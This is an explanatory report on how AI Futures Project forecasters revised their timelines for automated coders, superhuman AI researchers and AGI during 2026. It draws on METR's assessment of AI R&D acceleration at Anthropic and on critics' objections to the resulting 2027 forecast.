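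The model's slow takeoff came largely from its treatment of research taste. After AI has taken over research, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste. This loop speeds up only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. At Lifland's median settings it does not, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's research uplift would take 20% longer than the last. In the April takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The new estimate is very uncertain, and the doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations.

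His AGI date therefore moved later because he expected full coding automation later and a longer gap between that and AGI. In April he had added one year to his superhuman coder median to get his AGI date.

The move from 2030 for an SC to mid-2032 for an AC understates the delay, because an AC is an easier milestone. In the new model, an SC comes roughly a year after an AC, so Lifland's AC date implies an SC in about mid-2033, about three years later than he expected in April. This conversion is rough, but the resulting delay is close to the three and a half years by which his AGI median moved.

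### Why Kokotajlo's dates were earlier

Kokotajlo's AGI median also moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, around 2030 in November, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved further, so the gap between them grew from three years to about four.

Part of the gap came from the settings each of them chose. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted an AC in about 2029, and with Lifland's, in late 2030. Changing the settings can easily produce a difference of that size. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth, his AC date moved to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they recently had, the date moved back to 2030. He was also unsure whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years.

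Lifland added a year and a half to the model's AC date, while Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. Kokotajlo felt that erring on the side of caution meant giving later dates, but he also had a strong intuition that an AC was at most five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He took seriously the possibility that AI would need to learn continuously on the job, or from much less data, but doubted either was necessary for AI to dramatically speed up its own development.

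He also had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast within about three months and already expected to move it earlier.

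## Why his medians moved earlier during 2026

In April 2026 Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) to mid-2030, mostly because of faster progress in coding. In August he moved it to January 2030. In November he and his colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. That change came mainly from an investigation of Anthropic.

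### Faster progress in coding

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's AC median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. His January figure was mid-2032, so the change was between a year and a half and two years. His TED-AI median moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033.

Lifland's medians moved earlier mainly because he lowered his estimate of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4.5. METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. Under exponential growth, if a milestone is 15 doublings away, shortening each doubling by a month moves its forecast date 15 months earlier.

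Lifland had also used a doubling time of 4.5 months in April 2025, then raised it when that year's models fell behind that pace. A handful of new models therefore caused part of the delay in his forecast and part of its reversal. Even after he returned to 4.5 months, his AC median was no earlier than his 2025 median for the harder superhuman coder (SC), because he had kept the corrections to how much AI speeds up research.

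The group also cited the success of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than it did.

AXRP published its interview with Lifland on 3 August 2026 but recorded it before the April update, so he gives his older medians in it.

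### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also made forecasts by comparing the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They projected when its later events would occur if progress continued at the same speed relative to the scenario. In February they estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

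The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, whereas the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. The overall figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, which they considered a worse indicator.

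At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Lifland's own AC median at the time was still in the early 2030s.

The estimated pace rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. These figures are not fully comparable with February's, because the group had since dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those scores, SWE-bench Verified, had been among the clearest misses, so removing it would have raised the estimate even without faster progress.

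Lifland does not seem to have relied much on this method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, two and a half years before his August median. Kokotajlo used it, but only to move his date one month earlier.

### The uplift method

In August, Lifland's AC median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and their co-author Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.

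Lifland's date moved by only about half a year, but the method behind it changed more. Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on the horizon required for an automated coder (AC), which nobody knows. The group began giving the most weight to how much AI improves the coding productivity of engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the wait for an AC is

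d × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date |
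|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |

The target matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more, and Lifland was more cautious about it. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the real figure was longer.

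The surveys are weak evidence for any particular doubling time. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later. If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But the first figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the increase may reflect the different respondents and averaging methods. The current uplift was also uncertain. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

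A third method used revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project extended this trend to its guess of a company's revenue when it achieved an AC.

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's settings, which made him more confident. The agreement is less reassuring for Lifland's forecast because he had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

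Lifland still put his own date later than the model's because of undiscovered errors and a possible shortage of training data, the same reasons he had given in January. He raised his estimates of how fast AI's research taste was improving after seeing work from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of it. But the group also began to simulate the time needed to train a new model before a company can use its software improvements, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

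The August forecasts also assumed that AI would progress as fast as technically feasible, with no delays from causes such as a government slowdown. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. If Lifland's earlier forecasts allowed for delays, removing that allowance would have moved his dates earlier even without new evidence about AI.

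### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the evidence that moved the group most in November. METR staff spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

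The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

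Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

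Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full case may be stronger than the published one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

The unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the public models' results alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but he thought the internal results ruled that out. He was also surprised that so many people hadn't expected METR's conclusion, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

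### From a 1.7-fold speedup to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's two estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4, and the estimate that includes other developers into 1.3.

Speeding up all AI progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, whose growth AI does not yet speed up much. If software accounts for half of progress, as Lifland assumed in April 2025, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast.

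The group had not expected this so soon. In August, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November was below 4% even in the model with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The group now calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after judging it to be well behind three months earlier.

It then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

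| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
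| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation will not speed up progress further, so they could give dates that are too late. On the other hand, the group acknowledged that staff may overstate their uplift. Most of the methods also rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both, so an error in those would affect several dates.

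For the last method, the group ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted date was later, because the remaining runs accelerated more gradually.

This procedure relies on a model that had just made a large error. Discarding the other runs is correct if the model had the right structure and the world happened to follow one of its unlikely paths. But if the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match November by accident and predict 2027 poorly. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

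All the authors nevertheless forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That range covers the whole group, so it does not show whether Lifland's own TED-AI median was in 2027 or later.

The joint forecast that a SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027 implies that his AC median is no later than that, because a SAR must also qualify as an AC. His AC median in August was January 2030, so it moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

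### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives several reasons why he changed his mind. One is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer often accept that AI may soon automate that research, but think that progress in other fields will depend on slower work, such as collecting data. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection applies to the TED-AI forecast but not to the SAR forecast.

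His argument about computing power affects both. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause of the speedup, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thought Anthropic had probably expanded its experiment compute unusually fast, since researchers who get more done with AI can also make good use of more experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, if experiment compute grew twice as fast as usual, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

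He also doubted the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12-fold in informal Slack polls in October. By his calculation, even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculated that this implied an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But OpenAI's question compared its newest models with GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be only slightly higher.

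How much these two arguments explain depends on which of METR's estimates is right. Multiplying a 1.24-fold effect from experiments by a 1.11-fold effect from AI gives about 1.4, which is METR's estimate with other developers included. If that is the real acceleration, Tadepalli's explanation roughly accounts for it, and AI's share is small. If the pace of progress has doubled, a 1.24-fold effect from experiments leaves a 1.6-fold speedup to explain, close to the group's figure of 1.7.

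Tadepalli also noted that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models had caught up on public benchmarks, which would be hard to explain if better internal models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive research advantage. He accepted that DeepMind was probably still behind on unreleased models, so this is weaker evidence than his argument about computing power.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed much less with the group. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thought the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

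Later in November, METR reported that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A day later, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts extrapolated from METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He thought OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI was better evidence. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The November forecast does not depend directly on time horizons, but METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled applies to well-specified tasks. If AI is improving much more slowly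 at messy work, a company could see its benchmark scores rise twice as fast and still need its human researchers after 2027.
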